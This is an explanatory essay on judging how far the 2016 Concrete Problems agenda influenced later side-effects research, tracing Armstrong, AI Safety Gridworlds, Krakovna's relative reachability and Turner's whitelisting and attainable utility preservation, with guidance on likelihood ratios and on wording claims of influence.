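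A more serious mistake is to multiply ratios for pieces of evidence that overlap. If an author tells the same story in a talk, a podcast and a blog post, the second and third tellings should add almost nothing, because all three come from one person's memory. Treating them as independent would multiply the odds by 125 and raise the chance from 10% to 93%. The acknowledgment in the table might also overlap with the interview. If the author thanked the agenda's author only because she believed the agenda had given her the question, the acknowledgment should have a ratio of about 1, and the final figure falls from 29% to 22%. The evaluator should ask how surprising each new piece of evidence would be to someone who already knew the rest.

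### Where the idea of low impact came from

Avoiding side effects is a good test case because it is one of the five problems in *Concrete Problems*, and several of the people involved in the research have described their work in public.

The idea of penalizing an AI for the size of its effects on the world is older than the agenda. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI risk, first suggested it around 2012, judging by the dates in Barnett's *Understanding Recent Impact Measures* (2019). Barnett writes that very little published work developed the idea in the five years after Armstrong's first suggestions, and that research picked up markedly in the two years before August 2019.

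In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017), Armstrong and Levinstein proposed tracking many variables and penalizing the AI for moving them away from the values they would have had if it had done nothing. They posted the paper in May 2017, eleven months after the agenda, but its title page is dated 2015. Its alphabetical reference list begins with Armstrong, so Amodei isn't in it. The claim that the agenda gave Armstrong and Levinstein their idea therefore fails the hoop test.

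The increase that Barnett describes began about a year after the agenda came out, which is weak evidence that the agenda contributed to it. But reinforcement learning and AI safety were both growing over the same period, so some increase was likely even without the agenda.

### AI Safety Gridworlds

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduced a set of small test environments for safety problems, built on chessboard-like grids. In the side effects environment, a box blocks the agent's way to its goal. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it stays for good, while a slightly longer one leaves it where the agent could push it back. The agent is rewarded only for reaching the goal quickly, but a separate score that it can't see deducts points for trapping the box. Both learning agents the team tested trapped it.

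The team, all at DeepMind, released the environments in November 2017, 17 months after the agenda, so the agenda probably came early enough to influence them. The citations are more informative than usual. Leike and colleagues list eight problems and give most of them a reference. Four of the eight are also on the 2016 agenda, but the team cites the agenda only for side effects. They cite older technical work for safe exploration and distributional shift, and a 2016 piece by Clark and Amodei for reward hacking, which they call reward gaming. They also use the agenda's example of a robot that breaks a vase while moving a box, and discuss several of the agenda's proposed solutions, so somebody on the team clearly knew that part of it well.

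It is less clear whether the agenda led them to build the environments. They cite it and three other agendas as attempts to turn concerns about AI into technical problems. In the announcement, *Specifying AI safety problems in simple environments*, Leike, Krakovna and Orseau (2017) write that the paper "builds on a recent shift towards empirical testing" and refer readers to *Concrete Problems*. This is the researchers' own statement from the time, but in it they credit a shift in the field and give the agenda as an example.

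Leike, Martic and Legg had also just worked with two of the agenda's authors, Christiano and Amodei, on learning from human preferences. They could have picked up an interest in side effects or experiments from those colleagues even if the agenda had never been written. The evidence supports the claim that the agenda influenced how the team described the problem, and perhaps that it helped put side effects on their list of eight problems.

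### Krakovna's relative reachability

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, proposed a way to make an agent avoid the corner. Four of the five authors had worked on the gridworlds. They separated a side-effects penalty into two parts: a baseline, which is the state of the world used for comparison, and a measure of how far the agent has departed from it. Their measure looks at the options the agent has removed. In a slightly simplified form of the version Barnett gives:

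penalty = average over all states x of max(R(b, x) − R(c, x), 0)

Here c is the current state, and b is the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing. R(b, x) measures how easily the agent could get from b to x, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose a room has 100 possible states, and the vase is intact in 50 of them. If the agent breaks the vase, it can no longer reach those 50 states, though it could have if it had done nothing, so the penalty is 0.5.

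The comparison with doing nothing could have come from the agenda or from Armstrong and Levinstein, since both had suggested it. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Victoria Krakovna said she thought the idea was "first introduced" in Armstrong and Levinstein's paper. Her answer was partly prompted, since the host, Daniel Filan, had just brought up that paper. But he had mentioned it as an example of research without experiments, and she volunteered the credit.

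She also called the gridworld with the box a "natural starting point" for testing her method, so the agenda could have influenced her project indirectly if it influenced the gridworlds. The agenda probably didn't draw her into AI safety, because she had already co-founded the Future of Life Institute by the time it appeared.

If we start with a 10% chance that the project depended on the agenda, her credit to another source might halve the odds, leaving a chance of about 5%. This is a rough guess, and it would be several times higher if Krakovna or Leike said that the team had included side effects among the eight problems because of the 2016 agenda.

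### How Turner began

The best evidence comes from Alex Turner, who at the start of 2018 was a second-year doctoral student working on molecules. In *Swimming Upstream*, a blog post from later that year, he writes that he wanted to apply for a summer internship at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI). The application required a research proposal, but he had "yet to read a single result in AI safety". He read the 29 pages of *Concrete Problems* and started on the problem he found most interesting. After about twenty minutes of thinking he had an idea, which he then tested with experiments.

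The idea was *whitelisting*, in which the designer gives the agent a list of acceptable changes to objects and penalizes it for any others. *Worrying about the Vase*, the post in which Turner presented the method under his username, TurnTrout, opens with the agenda's passage about the vase. In 100 randomly generated grid worlds, an ordinary learning agent broke more than 80 vases. The agent with the whitelist finished every level without breaking any, at least when its sensors weren't too noisy.

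This account is close to conclusive evidence that the agenda prompted whitelisting. Turner wrote it within months, in a post about changing careers, when nobody was studying the agenda's influence. He names the document and what he did next. He had also read hardly anything else on the subject, so few other papers could have given him the problem. In a comment under *Worrying about the Vase*, he writes that he "set out to make progress on one of the Concrete Problems". The comment agrees with the longer account but adds little evidence because it comes from the same person.

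The evidence that whitelisting *depended* on the agenda is weaker. A ratio of 15 for Turner's account would raise the starting 10% to 63%. But according to another comment, Satinder Singh's laboratory had recently published a similar method, which also used lists of permitted changes. Turner's reply suggests that he hadn't known about it. The laboratory may have got the problem from the agenda too, in which case its work would be little evidence of what would have happened without the agenda. It therefore deserves only a mild ratio, perhaps 0.8, which lowers the probability to 57%.

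Another reason not to raise the estimate much further is that Turner might have come across the problem of side effects at CHAI even if he had won the internship with a different proposal. He planned to spend the summer there extending whitelisting and inverse reward design, a method that Leike and colleagues had already described as promising for avoiding side effects.

The agenda also doesn't seem to be why he moved into AI safety. He had already decided to apply when he opened it. By his account, his career changed course when Anna Salamon, whom he knew through a rationality workshop, asked him, "Why are you working on molecules, then?" Without the agenda, he would probably still have looked for a safety problem and might have found one in interpretability or reward learning. In that case, the agenda only changed which safety problem he worked on. But he doubted that he could compete for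 the internship that year, and without a short, readable list of problems he might not have finished a proposal.

### From whitelisting to attainable utility

Turner's better-known method is *attainable utility preservation*, which he introduced in September 2018. It penalizes an agent for changing its own ability to achieve a range of other goals:

penalty for action a = sum over goals r of |Q(r, a) − Q(r, nothing)|

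Q(r, a) is how well the agent could achieve goal r after taking action a, and Q(r, nothing) is the same measure after taking no action. In the gridworld with the box, an agent that traps the box can no longer achieve goals that involve moving it, so it receives a penalty.

The agenda's influence on this method was indirect. Whitelisting gave the agent a reason to stop other people from breaking vases too, a flaw Turner called clinginess. According to Barnett, Turner found some of the requirements for a good penalty only after seeing how hard it was to make methods like whitelisting work. Turner has recalled writing down the new equation at a library whiteboard after coffee with a friend. He also knew about Krakovna's method, which he had discussed in the whitelisting post, but Barnett's understanding is that Turner didn't set out to generalize it.

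If there is a 57% chance that whitelisting depended on the agenda, and a 70% chance that attainable utility depended on whitelisting, there is about a 40% chance that attainable utility depended on the agenda by this route. Each extra step lowers the chance, so long chains of influence are usually weaker than they sound.

When Turner discussed this research on AXRP in September 2021, he said he had pursued it partly because he hoped to get useful work from a very capable AI without letting it change the world too much. That doesn't contradict his earlier account, since a person can take a problem from a list and keep working on it for another reason. But an evaluator who had only the 2021 explanation could easily underestimate how much the agenda influenced his choice of topic.

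### Which effects the evidence supports

The evidence is strongest that the agenda changed who worked on side effects. Turner began working on them because he read the agenda, and he later developed one of the two methods that Barnett considers most significant.

There is also good evidence that the agenda affected how researchers presented their work. Krakovna's team used it as their reference for side effects, and Turner quoted its vase passage at the top of his post. By 2021 Krakovna could introduce a robot that breaks a vase as "a classic toy example". Someone would have to check how earlier papers described the problem to be sure that the vocabulary came from the agenda.

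It is harder to say whether the agenda led to important results. Whitelisting probably wouldn't exist without it, but Turner soon replaced that method. Attainable utility matters more, but Krakovna regards it as a variation of the same idea as her relative reachability, which came out about three months earlier. Without Turner, the field would have had one version of the idea instead of two, and might have taken longer to notice how general it was.

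The evidence that the agenda sped up this research is weak. Research did pick up after the agenda, but nobody has shown when Krakovna's team would otherwise have started. The agenda may have influenced the method used in the gridworlds, given the remark about empirical testing. It is less likely to have influenced the inaction baseline, which Krakovna traces to Armstrong and Levinstein.

We can't extend these conclusions to everyone who cites *Concrete Problems*. Turner stands out because he wrote about his decisions in unusual detail. Other researchers may have started in the same way without posting about it, and many others surely started differently. His case shows that the agenda redirected at least one productive researcher, but not how many others it redirected.

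### How strongly to word a claim

Evaluators often have reasonable evidence but overstate it through their choice of verb. The wordings below run roughly from the weakest claim to the strongest.

| Wording | Evidence it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| "is cited by" | A reference | Every paper in a citation count |
| "was known to the authors of" | Details from the agenda in the text, or the authors' word for it | The agenda and *AI Safety Gridworlds* |
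| "helped to frame" | A passage that uses the agenda to present the problem | The agenda and *AI Safety Gridworlds* |
| "influenced" | Dates that fit, and an account or record of a particular choice that the agenda affected | The agenda and Turner's choice of problem |
| "prompted" | An unprompted account, or a record from the time, that names the agenda as the reason the project began | The agenda and whitelisting |
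| "brought forward" | Evidence that the team or somebody else would have done the work later, and roughly when | No good example in this case |
| "would not have happened without" | Everything that "prompted" requires, plus evidence about the team's other options, other sources of the idea and rival teams | Possibly whitelisting, but the evidence falls short |

The last two wordings need a time limit and a subject. Somebody could investigate the claim "Turner would not have developed whitelisting by 2020." The claim "Side-effects research would not have happened without *Concrete Problems*" has no time limit, and Armstrong's earlier work contradicts it.

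Claims about a whole field need different evidence from claims about a project. The claim that an agenda "shaped the field" needs a comparison between topics or equally good evidence. Ten well-documented cases like Turner's would not be enough, because the field might have grown in the same way with other people doing the work.

"The agenda had no influence on relative reachability" is a strong claim that also needs evidence, and a missing mention in a podcast can't support it. No direct evidence shows that the agenda prompted relative reachability, and the obvious next step is to ask Krakovna how she chose the problem.
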